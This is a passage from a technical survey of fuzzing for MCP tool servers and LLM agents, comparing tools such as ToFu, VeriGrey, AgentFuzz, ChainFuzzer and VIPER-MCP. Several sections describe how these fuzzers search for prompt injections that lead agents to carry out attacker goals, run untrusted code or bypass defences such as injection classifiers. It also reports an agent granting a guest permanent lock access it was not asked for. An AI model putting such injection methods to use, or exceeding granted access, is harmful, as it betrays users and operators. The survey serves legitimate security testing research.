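| ToolFuzz | 92 | 56 |
| VIPER-MCP, before confirmation | 48 | 36 |
| VIPER-MCP, after confirmation | 11 | 7 |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 46 | 23 |

These counts aren't a ranking of the analysers, because each looks for something different. ToFu's total consists of bugs that people verified, while many of the other totals consist of raw warnings. CodeQL, for instance, often flagged code that logs variables with sensitive-sounding names, which is unrelated to a tool's arguments.

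Other analysers also flagged 110 of the 118 servers that ToFu flagged, although not necessarily for the same bug. ToFu's main advantage is stronger evidence. For 326 of its 508 candidates, it directly observed a dangerous operation or found the hostile text unaltered in the output. For the other 182, the only evidence was that the tool had reported success on an input it should have refused.

ToFu's reliance on descriptions also avoided some false alarms. One tool runs scripts that the caller supplies. VIPER-MCP's judge accepted it as exploitable after an agent used it to run a command. ToFu called the same tool successfully more than 2,000 times and reported nothing, because running code is the tool's documented purpose.

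### Speed, time and repeatability

ToFu makes about 45 calls a second, far below the 500 that AFL++'s developers recommend. At ToFu's speed, the standard budget of one minute allows roughly 2,700 calls per tool.

Even so, coverage levelled off quickly. Ananto and colleagues gave 34 servers a 24-hour run each. Within the first minute, 73% of the tools reached 90% of their final coverage, and 56% reached all of it. Some took longer, such as one in a fantasy-football server that went from 187 edges after a minute to 495 by the end. But none of the eight tools that the paper plots in detail gained any coverage after about an hour.

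This may be due more to the tools than to the fuzzer. Many tools are thin wrappers around a library, an application or an online service. A browser tool, for example, may have little code of its own and leave most of the work to Chromium, where ToFu doesn't measure coverage. For JavaScript, ToFu counts only blocks in the server's own files, up to 1,024 per tool. It can therefore reach all of the wrapper's code while exercising little of the software behind it.

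Ananto and colleagues conclude that time doesn't limit ToFu. One minute per tool was enough to find 231 of the 253 bugs, and the other 22 appeared between 111 seconds and 70 minutes into a tool's run. But those 22 came from the long runs, which covered only 34 servers. About 20% of the bugs in those runs first appeared after the first minute. If the same share held for the other 239 servers, longer runs on them would add a few dozen bugs.

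Repeated runs produce similar totals, but the individual reports vary. Three one-minute runs on all 273 servers produced 436, 428 and 427 reports, before any checking by hand. Only 342 reports appeared in all three. Any two runs shared 75% to 81% of their combined reports, so roughly one report in eight from one run was missing from the other. Ananto and colleagues had saved the model's choices and reused them in each run, so all of this variation came from the fuzzer. A single run of ToFu that produces no report on a tool doesn't show that the tool is safe.

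### Which parts mattered

Ananto and colleagues also removed parts of ToFu and repeated the one-minute runs. They didn't verify these reports by hand, and each reduced version ran only once:

| Version | Reports | Change | Tools executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ToFu, average of three runs | 430 | | About 1,500 |
| Fixed rules write the seeds instead of the model | 396 | −8% | 1,371 |
| The model doesn't choose checks | 311 | −28% | 1,501 |
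| Both model stages removed | 293 | −32% | 1,369 |
| No seeds at all | 244 | −43% | 1,258 |

The percentages are based on reports, which for some weaknesses are a poor guide to real bugs. The complete runs each contained about 40 reports of server-side request forgery, but the main evaluation had seven such bugs after verification and merging.

Dropping the model's choice of checks did not change how many tools ToFu executed, but it removed every report of path traversal, because the check that produces them runs only if the model selects it. ToFu may still have triggered the same failures without detecting them, so the 28% loss comes from the oracle rather than the inputs.

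Without seeds, reports of path traversal fell from about 100 to one, although the check for it was still active. Atheris still had coverage feedback and a minute per tool, but it almost never built a path that led out of a folder. In the GNU patch experiment, by contrast, the fuzzer used edge feedback to turn a dummy file into a valid list of changes. The seeds have to supply the hostile value for path traversal, probably because a file tool runs much the same code for a permitted path as for a forbidden one, so getting closer to a forbidden path reaches no new edges that could guide the fuzzer.

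Fixed rules can generate the seeds instead of a language model. When such rules filled in the schema from the prepared collection of hostile values, ToFu still produced 92% of its reports. With no model at all, it produced about two-thirds of them.

Removing the tracers cut reports on Python servers from 169 to 107. Reports on JavaScript servers hardly changed, as one would expect.

### The missing ablations

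The ToFu paper and its appendices include no run without coverage feedback and no run that ignores the schema, so the separate value of each remains unmeasured for ToFu. Squirrel's ablation covered both coverage feedback and validity.

The indirect evidence on coverage feedback is mixed. Early saturation suggests that most of the coverage comes from the seeds, and Vikram and Padhye found that guidance added almost nothing once an agent had written a good generator. The rise from 187 to 495 edges in one tool suggests that mutation continues to help in some cases, but random mutation without feedback might have done the same. A direct test would compare runs with and without coverage feedback, using the same seeds, decoder, checks and time limit. ToFu already collects the coverage data that Hatfield-Dodds and Dygalo found hard to get for web APIs, so the experiment should be fairly easy to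 run.

The case for preserving the schema is more intuitive, since a server would reject most requests with randomly damaged JSON. A middle option is to keep the JSON intact but break the schema, for example by sending a list where the tool expects a number. Servers are supposed to reject such calls. If one doesn't, the tool's code receives a value its developer didn't plan for, like the job number of zero that crashed TiDB. ToFu's wrongly typed seeds test this a little, but the paper doesn't report how many bugs those seeds found.

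### Getting past a tool's first checks

In 88 servers, at least one other analyser found something and ToFu didn't. ToFu can't detect some of these cases, such as risky settings that never show up as an event during a call. But in about 63% of the 88, ToFu never reached the tool's main code because the server failed to start, hung at startup, or rejected every input because of its schema, a credential or a format.

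A database rejects a query for similar reasons. A failed schema check resembles a syntax error. ToFu builds its calls from the schema, so if a server rejects all of them at this check, it presumably enforces some constraint that the harness doesn't reproduce. A failed format check is more like a semantic error, since the argument has the right type but the wrong kind of content. In both cases the fuzzer wastes its time on inputs that are rejected early, as AFL did with most of its SQLite queries.

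Credentials have no real counterpart in Squirrel's experiments. Squirrel can create any table a query needs, but a fuzzer can't create an account with an outside company by mutating a call. On one server, ToFu executed all 123 tools, but only one ever succeeded, because the others failed at login. Ananto and colleagues expect that seeds with valid identifiers would close part of the gap. For the rest, a tester would have to supply test accounts or build imitations of the outside services. Much of the work of reaching a tool's code may therefore be setting up its environment, which no mutation method can do.

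Giving a tool a realistic environment also makes testing it more dangerous. Dropping the database cleans up most of the effects of a Squirrel test, but a tool can affect anything it can reach. During ToFu's runs, one server deleted files outside its workspace, another closed terminal sessions it didn't own, and a third started processes without limit. Ananto and colleagues ran each fuzzer in a sandbox, partly to contain such damage.

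### Bugs that need more than one call

ToFu tests each call separately, so it can't find a bug that appears only after one call has created something and another has changed or deleted it. With the shopping tool, for example, ToFu would have no valid basket identifier to send. Ananto and colleagues leave testing sequences of calls to future work.

Sequences of tool calls may account for a substantial share of the problems in MCP servers. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) applies static analysis to 10,121 servers and reports 27,123 possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involve a chain of tools. These chains are hard to see in the source code because the tools don't call each other directly, and a model or a user connects them while the agent is running.

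A fuzzer could start with RESTler's method and match a value that one tool returns to an argument that another tool needs. Ananto and colleagues suggest something similar. Matching would work for a basket identifier that appears in the first response. It would be harder for the indirect dependencies that *ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes, where one tool saves something to a shared place and another picks it up later. If the first tool writes a file, for example, its response may contain nothing for the fuzzer to pass on.

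## What replaces code coverage when a model chooses the calls?

ToFu can use edge coverage because it leaves the model out. When a model chooses the calls, a tester needs another way to tell that an agent has done something new. VeriGrey, a fuzzer Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, uses the sequence of tool calls. In its main experiment this feedback clearly helped, but a better way of writing the test inputs helped more.

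### What branches can and can't show

Zhang and colleagues reject branch coverage because an agent's own code runs in much the same way whichever tool the model picks. This is right about the model's choices, but the surrounding code does branch on the model's output when it parses what the model writes, looks up the tool, checks permissions and handles errors. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) traced the code that depends on model output in ten popular open-source agents. On average, it made up 22% of the lines and 32% of the branches. The developers' own tests ran only 44% of those lines and 41% of those branches, and detected about a third of the small faults that Xiong and colleagues planted there.

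Xiong and colleagues then built a test generator for this code. It found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the paper was submitted. So code coverage is still worth measuring in an agent. It shows how thoroughly the tests exercise the ordinary software, but not whether the model will forward a confidential file after reading a hostile email.

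Mutating the inputs is also a problem, because an email or a web page has no grammar for a mutator to preserve, and the agent's model can ignore text that doesn't fit its task. VeriGrey therefore uses a language model as its mutator to rewrite the test text to fit the user's task.

### Recording sequences of tool calls

VeriGrey wraps each tool in a small function that logs the call and then lets the tool run as usual. In Python, this takes one extra line at each place where the agent invokes a tool. The tester supplies a user task, such as fixing a bug, and a list of unwanted actions that the test texts will try to cause. The fuzzer then works as follows:

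1. It runs the agent once with each starting text and logs the tool calls in order. Each entry contains the tool's name and arguments.
2. It picks a seed text and has the language model rewrite it. The model also receives the calls that the old text led to.
3. It runs the agent on the new text and logs the calls again.
4. If the agent carries out the unwanted action, the fuzzer saves the text as a finding.
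5. If not, it compares the log with all the earlier ones and keeps the text as a seed if the sequence is new.
6. It gives a seed one mutation for bringing a new tool, one for a new transition (one call following another for the first time) and one for a new sequence as a whole.

Suppose an agent can read a calendar, check the weather and set a reminder. The user asks whether Friday's picnic is likely to stay dry. With the starting text, the agent calls read_calendar and then get_weather. Three rewritten texts produce the following logs, in this order. None causes the unwanted action, and the arguments for each tool stay the same.

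| Logged sequence | New tool? | New transition? | New sequence? | Mutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_calendar, get_weather, set_reminder | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| get_weather, read_calendar | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| read_calendar, get_weather, read_calendar | No | No | Yes | 1 |

The last log contains no new transition because the agent has already gone from the calendar to the weather and from the weather to the calendar. If a fourth text led only to read_calendar and get_weather, the fuzzer would discard it because the starting text led to the same calls.

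Transitions between tools are much like edges between blocks of code. But VeriGrey also keeps any text that produces a new overall sequence of tool calls, which makes it less selective than AFL++. AFL++ ignores one extra pass through a long loop, while VeriGrey would keep a text that made the agent check the weather one more time. Keeping such texts would overfill the queue at hundreds of runs a second, but it matters less when a fuzzer runs an agent only 100 times.

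It is harder to decide whether arguments should count. Zhang and colleagues define a logged call as the tool's name together with its arguments. Taken literally, this makes an email with one changed word a new call, so an agent that writes a lot of free text would produce a new sequence on almost every run. But ignoring arguments would make very different actions look identical in coding agents, which do much of their work through a single tool that runs shell commands. In a test on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, VeriGrey achieved one of the harder goals only after failed attempts that had each tried a new shell command. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the two ways of counting.

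The log also misses cases where an agent gives the user false information without calling a tool. And VeriGrey runs each text only once, so its results don't show whether a new sequence comes from the text or from the model's randomness.

### How much the feedback helped

Zhang and colleagues tested VeriGrey on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. It supplies user tasks, attacker's goals and a handwritten check for each goal. They ran 97 campaigns, one per user task, for each combination of method and model. Each campaign allowed at most 100 runs of the agent and had 8.7 goals on average. The score is the share of goals that the agent carried out at least once:

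| Model | Black-box fuzzer | VeriGrey | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 70.7% | 33.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.8% | 47.4% | 10.6 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 67.6% | 81.7% | 14.1 |

Each model rewrote the test texts and also ran the agent, so a high score may mean that the model is easy to mislead, good at writing misleading text, or both.

Zhang and colleagues wrote the black-box fuzzer themselves. They based it on AgentVigil, which Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) introduced as *AGENTFUZZER*, because the code for AgentVigil wasn't public. Their version keeps every rewritten text, mutates each one once, and doesn't try to fit the text to the user's task. It therefore lacks both of VeriGrey's main features. Putting its result beside those of the ablation, which used GPT-4.1, gives a rough picture of what each feature adds:

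| | Ordinary rewriting | Rewriting that fits the user's task |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback from tool calls | 37.7% | 59.6% |
| Feedback from tool calls | 44.0% | 70.7% |

Removing feedback from the complete VeriGrey lowered its performance by 11.1 points. Zhang and colleagues report that removing task-aware rewriting lowered it by 25.8 points, although the averages they give differ by 26.7. Feedback added about 6 points with ordinary rewriting and 11 with task-aware rewriting, so the two features seem to reinforce each other, as validity and feedback did in Squirrel.

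Feedback mattered most for the hard goals, which take more steps or involve more sensitive actions. Without it, success on these goals fell by 21.7 points, from 43.3% to 21.6%, compared with a fall of 9 or 10 points on the easier ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewarding new tool calls favours texts that lead to the long sequences hard goals need. Edge coverage similarly lets a fuzzer build on partial progress.

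But it isn't certain that keeping new sequences produced the gain. VeriGrey also includes the log of what the agent did last time in the input to the model that rewrites the text. The version without feedback apparently lost this as well, so some of the 11.1 points may come from this information. An experiment could separate the two effects by leaving the log in the rewriter's input and choosing seeds at random. Each task also had only one campaign in each setting, so the results don't directly measure variation by chance.

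Zhang and colleagues then tried four defences on about a third of the tasks, again with GPT-4.1. Repeating the user's request after every tool call cut the black-box fuzzer's success from 41.2% to 17.4%, but reduced VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. Marking tool output as data barely affected either fuzzer's success. A classifier that stops the agent when it detects an injection reduced VeriGrey's success to 21.6%, but it was so sensitive that the agent completed only 50.4% of user tasks without an attack, down from 85.0%.

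The best defence was a filter that picks the tools needed for the user's task in advance and blocks the rest. It cut VeriGrey's success rate to 17.4%, and the agent still completed 81.7% of user tasks when not under attack. The black-box fuzzer's success rate was 12.8%, so VeriGrey's lead shrank to 4.6 percentage points. This may be partly because fewer tools leave fewer sequences to explore.

Newer models have replaced all three used in the main experiment. Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenClaw, a personal assistant, with the more recent Kimi-K2.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They started from ten malicious add-ons that people had uploaded to OpenClaw's public registry. On each model, only one of the ten originals worked. With up to 20 runs per add-on, VeriGrey found working variants of all ten on Kimi-K2.5, nine on Opus 4.6 and eight on GPT-5.2.

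These models have successors too, but the test shows that resisting a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist a search for new ones. The test had no black-box comparison or ablation, so it doesn't show whether feedback from tool calls still helps with stronger models. The Gemini CLI test did include a black-box comparison, in which VeriGrey achieved nine of ten goals and the black-box fuzzer achieved six, but it used Gemini 2.5 models.

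### Measuring what remains untested

VeriGrey can detect that an agent has done something new, but not how much is left to find, because the number of possible tool-call sequences has no practical limit. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), no widely accepted standard exists for when an agent has been tested enough, and developers decide project by project. Some researchers have proposed measures with a fixed total, which at least show what remains untested.

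The simplest replacement is the share of an agent's tools that the tests have triggered. If the tests trigger three of ten tools, coverage is 30%. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses this as one of five measures and acknowledges that one trivial call to a tool counts as much as many varied ones.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, count more of the structure in systems where several agents share the work. Their main example is an airline's customer service system with three agents and two tools. One agent answers questions, one changes seats, and one passes each customer to the right agent. The tests should cover all three agents, the two permitted pairings of agent and tool, the four forbidden pairings, and the four handoffs between agents, 13 items in total. A forbidden pairing counts as covered only if the log contains explicit evidence,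 such as a blocked call, because a restriction has not really been tested if the agent never tried to use the forbidden tool.

Across ten such systems, the generated tests covered 54 of 75 permitted pairings and 36 of 48 handovers. They also triggered 23 of the 248 forbidden pairings, so aiming a test at each restriction can find real failures. Kahani and Bagherzadeh didn't set out to test whether higher coverage finds more failures than the same number of ordinary tests, and they note that full coverage wouldn't guarantee correct or safe behaviour.

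Neither of these measures records which arguments the agent uses. *INTENTEST* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a tester, later renamed *TAI3*, that looks for mistakes on ordinary requests, without any attacker. For each argument of a tool, a language model lists the kinds of value a user might ask for and sorts them into valid, invalid and missing. It then divides the valid and invalid values into equivalence classes, groups of values that the agent should handle in the same way.

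One example in the TAI3 paper is a tool that pays bills. For the payment date, the valid classes are an ordinary date and 29 February in a leap year. The invalid classes are a date written with slashes and an impossible date such as 30 February. A missing date is a separate class. The tool's five arguments have 25 classes in total. TAI3 writes one request for each class, rewords it without changing its meaning, and uses a small language model to predict which versions are most likely to lead the agent to make a mistake. It runs only the top few because running an agent is slow and expensive.

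This can expose calls that are valid under the schema but wrong for the user. In one case, a user asked a smart-lock agent to give a guest access every week. The tool couldn't set up recurring access, so the agent gave the guest permanent access when it should have refused or asked what to do.

The classes also show how repetitive some benchmarks are. Agent-SafetyBench has 60 test cases for a tool that sends email, but they fall into only 4 of the 35 classes that Feng and colleagues' method produced. The method covers every class by design because it starts with a request for each one. Its coverage therefore describes the tester's inputs and would be complete before the agent ran. The method also treats arguments one at a time, so it has no class for a return flight that leaves before the outbound one, or for two calls made in the wrong order.

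Feng and colleagues found at least one error in 62% to 64% of classes, compared with 56% to 58% for a simpler way of rewording the requests. Spreading tests across classes plausibly finds a wider range of errors, but the experiments don't test this, because both versions used the same classes and the ablation removed other parts of the method. The models used in the experiments, such as GPT-4o-mini, are now old.

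U-Fuzz counts the changes that a fuzzer has tried. Meng, Tang and colleagues (*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong*, September 2026) built it to test how agents use long-term memory, which holds facts from earlier conversations. An agent can store a fact correctly but fail to retrieve it when the user rephrases a question, or it can keep using an old address after the user has moved.

At the start of each round, U-Fuzz lists every combination of a seed, a kind of change and a specific thing to change. Meng and colleagues call these combinations mutation obligations. For example, an agent might remember the time and place of a dental appointment, and a seed might ask for the time. The fuzzer could rephrase the question, ask for the place, ask for something the agent was never told, move the appointment, delete it or change an unrelated fact. If these six are the only obligations and the fuzzer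 has run a valid test for five of them, mutation coverage is 83%.

This prevents the fuzzer from using its whole budget on paraphrases. But like TAI3's classes, it measures the tester's thoroughness, and an agent could respond to all six changes in the same way. Full coverage also includes only the kinds of change that someone thought of.

### Does more coverage find more failures?

In AgentVigil, Wang and colleagues use "coverage" to mean a count of successful attacks. The tool has no access to the agent's internals, so its only signal is whether an attack succeeded. It scores each attack text by the share of tasks on which it succeeds, and adds a bonus for succeeding on tasks where earlier texts had failed.

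The disadvantage is that AgentVigil scores a near miss no higher than a complete failure. If an agent takes three of the four steps towards the attacker's goal, VeriGrey can use that partial progress, but AgentVigil can't. Instead, AgentVigil depends heavily on good starting texts. On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, these succeeded on 63% of tasks before any fuzzing, and fuzzing raised the rate to 71%. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded on 38%. In an ablation, Wang and colleagues replaced both the scoring and the seed selection method with random choice, and progress became much slower. The ablation doesn't show how much the coverage bonus contributed.

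AgentVigil's coverage is also specific to a model. The best texts from the o3-mini experiment succeeded on 3% of tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 12% for the benchmark's handwritten attacks.

Meng and colleagues' experiments offer a more direct test, because they report coverage and failures separately. Here coverage means the share of stored memories that the agent retrieved at least once. One of the fuzzers they compared with U-Fuzz was guided only by this measure. U-Fuzz also rewards new combinations of retrieved memories, and gives priority to tests in which rephrasing a question changes the ranking of memories a lot. Neither fuzzer uses the failures themselves as guidance. These are the averages of three runs on one benchmark, with 8,000 tests in each run:

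| Memory system | Coverage-guided fuzzer: memories reached | Coverage-guided fuzzer: failures | U-Fuzz: memories reached | U-Fuzz: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 59% | 27.7 | 62% | 45.3 |
| A-Mem | 54% | 31.3 | 55% | 73.3 |
| Graphiti | 47% | 30.3 | 46% | 62.0 |
| MemOS | 65% | 30.0 | 67% | 53.7 |

The two fuzzers reached nearly the same share of memories, but U-Fuzz found between 1.6 and 2.3 times as many failures. Reaching a memory once shows that the agent can find it, but not that the agent will use it correctly when the question changes. The share of tools triggered has the same weakness.

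Coverage did have some value. On Mem0, random mutation reached only 40% of the memories and found 12.7 failures, less than half as many as the coverage-guided fuzzer. But on A-Mem, a fuzzer that used a language model to pick promising tests reached only 38% of the memories and found 35.7 failures, slightly more than the coverage-guided one. Coverage seems more useful as a warning when it is low than as evidence of thorough testing when it is high.

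Meng and colleagues removed individual kinds of change and individual feedback signals from U-Fuzz, but never the obligations, so the effect of mutation coverage itself remains untested. They also tried U-Fuzz with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 while hiding which memories the agent retrieved, so that the fuzzer could only look for new kinds of response. U-Fuzz still found more failures than random mutation or an unguided language model.

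### The dispute over neuron coverage

Researchers debated a similar question about neural networks several years earlier. A network that classifies images runs the same code for every image, so code coverage shows almost nothing about how well the network has been tested. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. On three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images left 16% to 42% of neurons uncovered.

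Neuron coverage depends heavily on the choice of threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network with six neurons. Four have an output above 0, so coverage is 67% with a threshold of 0. With a threshold of 0.75, only one neuron counts and coverage falls to 17%.

An early paper, *DeepTest* (2017), found that neuron coverage in networks that steer cars varied with the steering angle, which suggested that coverage could help testers find unusual situations. But this linked coverage only to varied behaviour and didn't show a link to failures.

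Fuzzers that increased neuron coverage also searched for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to make a network err. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that this search, rather than the higher coverage, probably explained the faults the fuzzers found. VeriGrey's overall results are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because it combines feedback with a better way of writing attacks. Only the ablation begins to separate the effects of the two.

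Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They modified two standard attack algorithms to both cause errors and activate more neurons, and generated 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive link between neuron coverage and the number of errors found, while 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural.

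The paper warns against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though it doesn't call the measure useless. Part of the negative link may come from the paper's method, because an attack that also has to activate more neurons has less freedom to cause errors. Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that a measure will help find failures just because it resembles code coverage.

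Researchers have since proposed replacements, but these are disputed too. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* criticises NLC, a leading measure from 2023, for breaking two basic rules: adding a test should never lower coverage, and the order of the tests shouldn't matter. A plain set of tool sequences satisfies both rules, but that doesn't make it good at finding failures.

Fuzzers for language models are also using signals from individual neurons again. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) uses safety-related neurons to compare prompts before the model has written a response, because a label on the finished response can't distinguish two prompts that both failed. Like VeriGrey's log, this could reveal partial progress, but it requires access to the model's internals, which developers of commercial models rarely give outside testers.

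## Can a tester reliably make an agent issue a chosen call?

A tester can usually get an agent to issue a chosen call, but seldom on the first attempt. *ChainFuzzer* reported in March 2026 that agents followed the whole sequence of tool calls in 27.05% of runs when prompts told them step by step which tools to use, and in 95.45% of runs after the fuzzer had repaired those prompts.

A database executes any valid query it receives, so a fuzzer that changes the query also controls what the database does. A tester of a whole agent changes only the prompt, and the model selects the tool and its arguments. For example, a tester who wants the weather tool to receive "Atlantis" might ask for the weather there. The model might make that call, but it might also reply that Atlantis is a myth, or request the forecast for the Atlantis hotel in the Bahamas.

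VeriGrey rewards any new sequence of tools, so it can make progress without choosing the next call, but AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer and VIPER-MCP each target particular calls.

### Steering an agent towards a sink

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, introduced AgentFuzz, a directed greybox fuzzer for agents. A directed fuzzer favours inputs that come closer to a chosen place in the code, whereas AFL++ favours inputs that reach somewhere new. AgentFuzz's targets are sinks, such as a function that runs a string as Python code. It works as follows:

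1. Static analysis finds every place where the agent's code calls a sink, and traces back through the functions that lead there.
2. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes a prompt that should make the agent use them.
3. AgentFuzz runs the agent on the prompt, records which functions ran, and scores the prompt.
4. It picks a high-scoring prompt and changes either the request, so that the agent chooses the right component, or the data in the request, so that the component's argument passes a check in the code.
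5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until a harmless test value reaches the sink or five minutes have passed.

The score is 0.5 × match + 0.5 × (1 / distance) − penalty. A language model rates the match from 0 to 10, based on how closely the functions that ran resemble the ones that lead to the sink. The distance is the length of the shortest path through the code to the sink from any function that ran. The penalty grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same prompt, or another prompt for the same route, which stops it from getting stuck.

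With these weights, the match can add up to 5 points and the distance no more than half a point. The ablation also suggests that distance contributes little by itself:

| Version of AgentFuzz | Vulnerabilities found, of 35 known |
|---|---|
| Complete | 34 |
| Scores prompts by distance but not by match | 27 |
| Picks prompts at random | 26 |
| Doesn't mutate the prompts | 25 |
| Starts from stock prompts instead of generated ones | 19 |

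AgentFuzz found just one more vulnerability when it chose prompts by distance alone than when it chose them at random. Liu and colleagues explain that agents often look up a tool while running, so static analysis can't see a path from the agent's main code to the tool. AgentFuzz then treats the distance as infinite, so a prompt that almost makes the agent call the right tool scores no better on distance than one that makes it call an unrelated tool.

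The change to the data in step 4 is the closest AgentFuzz comes to mutating a tool call. In the paper's main example, a document search tool reaches a sink only if its argument contains a certain keyword. AgentFuzz identifies the failed condition and uses a constraint solver to find a value that would satisfy it. It then finds the longest text that the prompt and the argument share. The model presumably copied the argument from that part of the prompt, so AgentFuzz puts the new value there. This should work well as long as the model copies text literally.

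Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, all using GPT-4o. It identified 828 calls to sinks and found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents. Of these vulnerabilities, 23 had received CVE numbers. The testing took 69 hours of processor time, or about two hours per vulnerability. LLMSmith, an earlier tool that relies on static analysis, found 10 of the 34 vulnerabilities and raised 332 false alarms.

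Liu and colleagues also examined 83 of the sink calls that AgentFuzz had not flagged. In 78 of them, a user's prompt couldn't affect the value that reached the sink, and in another four the code checked the value strictly. The remaining one was a real vulnerability that took two messages in the same conversation to exploit. If the same proportion held for all the unflagged sink calls, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities, though an estimate based on one case is very rough. The tool's detection of 34 of 35 known vulnerabilities therefore probably overstates how thorough it is.

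*Autonomy Comes with Costs* applies directed greybox fuzzing to a different problem, looking for prompts that make an agent exhaust its resources.

### Getting several tools in the right order

AgentFuzz needs the agent to reach one sink, while ChainFuzzer tries to make it call several tools in a row, so that data from an early call ends up in a dangerous later one. In the paper's example, a user asks for a patch to fix a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but the agent ends up running untrusted code.

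ChainFuzzer first looks for tools whose inputs can reach a sink, then works backwards from each tool. It links two tools if a field that one returns could fill an argument of the other, or if one saves something that the other can later read. These rules produce many links that make no practical sense. For example, they link a tool that summarises a document to one that creates a database index, because both handle strings. ChainFuzzer therefore uses a language model to discard chains that no plausible task would need.

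This resembles the way Squirrel links columns to tables, but there are important differences:

| | Squirrel | ChainFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A column must belong to a table in the FROM clause | A download needs an address that a search returned |
| Source of the rule | Squirrel's developers wrote it for the SQL language | ChainFuzzer infers it from the tools' schemas and code |
| Source of the value | The fuzzer picks a name before the test runs | A tool produces the value during the test |
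| What carries the value | The text of the query | The model, or a shared file or record |
| What checks the link | The database engine | Usually nothing |

When Squirrel writes the same table name in two places, the connection between them is fixed, but a link in ChainFuzzer may fail because the model may ignore the address that a search returned, shorten it or choose another.

ChainFuzzer deals with this by repairing the prompt:

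1. A language model writes a prompt that asks for the tools in the intended order.
2. ChainFuzzer runs the agent and records each call, with its arguments, its result and any error.
3. A language model compares this record with the intended chain and describes what went wrong. For instance, a file may not exist yet, a later call may not have used an earlier result, or the agent may have picked a different tool.
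4. The model edits only the part of the prompt that caused the problem, such as by adding a step that creates the missing file.
5. ChainFuzzer repeats this until the agent follows the chain in five consecutive runs or the budget runs out.

FuzzySQL repairs failed queries in a similar way, but it can run the repaired query directly, whereas an agent still has to interpret ChainFuzzer's repaired request.

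Requiring five successes in a row filters out most unreliable prompts. A prompt that works 80% of the time would still pass about one time in three, and ChainFuzzer may test several versions of it.

Once it has a working prompt, ChainFuzzer puts a hostile value in the user's message or in content a tool will read, then checks whether the value has an unsafe effect at the sink. If the model refuses or weakens the value, ChainFuzzer tries variations.

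The test covered 20 popular open-source agent applications, all running on GPT-5.1, with 998 tools in total. ChainFuzzer extracted 2,388 possible chains and found stable prompts for 2,213 of them. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the applications, and 302 of these needed more than one tool. Without chain extraction, it found only 63. Without prompt repair, it found 96 from the same chains.

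The rise from 27.05% to 95.45% comes from a sample of 200 chains, each run ten times before repair and ten times after. The share of stable prompts in this sample rose from 9.5% to 92.5%. The original prompts did badly even though they already named the steps. Many of the failures seem to occur because something the call needs is missing, just as a mutated SQL query fails when it refers to a table that nobody has created.

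An agent can call the tools in a chain in order without data flowing between them as predicted. A manual check of the same 200 chains found that every link was genuine in 183. ChainFuzzer found stable prompts for 185, so agents must have reliably followed at least two of the other 17.

### When the agent changes the argument

Agents also change values before passing them to a tool. *VIPER-MCP* describes a tool that expects a web address containing a project number. The fuzzer's prompt asked for an address with a hostile value in place of the number, and the agent put an ordinary number back. In another case, the agent kept removing unusual characters from a file path. The fuzzer got a hostile address through in the next round, but it needed several more rounds for the file path.

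A tester who looks only at the tool's response might conclude that the tool handled a hostile value safely, when it never received one. VIPER-MCP therefore compares the value the agent was meant to send with the value in the actual request.

VIPER-MCP also scores two parts of the problem separately. One score, from 0 to 10, reflects whether the agent called the intended tool. The other reflects how far the chosen value got towards the sink. If the agent picks the wrong tool, VIPER-MCP rewrites the framing of the request. If the agent picks the right tool but the value doesn't reach the sink, VIPER-MCP keeps the framing and changes the value. Rewriting both at once could fix one part and break the other, much as changing one byte in ToFu can restructure a whole call.

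VIPER-MCP was tested on 130 servers with known vulnerabilities and triggered at least one vulnerability in 120 of them. Replacing its two kinds of mutation with a single general one reduced this to 86 servers, and picking prompts at random reduced it to 77. The 120 figure is somewhat inflated, because VIPER-MCP itself had discovered the vulnerabilities in 67 of the servers. Even if it succeeded on all 67 again, it also succeeded on 53 of the other 63, or 84%. Most of the 10 servers it missed have kinds of flaw that it doesn't model.

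VIPER-MCP also scanned 39,884 public code repositories with GPT-5.4. It found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and in each case an agent carried out the unsafe operation with an observable effect. By the time of the paper, 67 had CVE numbers.

Another experiment varied the models. One model wrote and scored the prompts, and another ran the agent. VIPER-MCP tried all 25 combinations of five models on the 130 vulnerable servers:

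| Model that writes and scores the prompts | Servers triggered, across five agent models |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 to 88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 to 80 |
| GLM-4-32B | 71 to 75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20 to 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 to 2 |

The results depended heavily on the tester's model and little on the agent's. Claude Haiku 4.5 did badly as the tester because it refused to write the test prompts. So a whole-agent fuzzer may find nothing because its own model refuses or fails to produce good tests.

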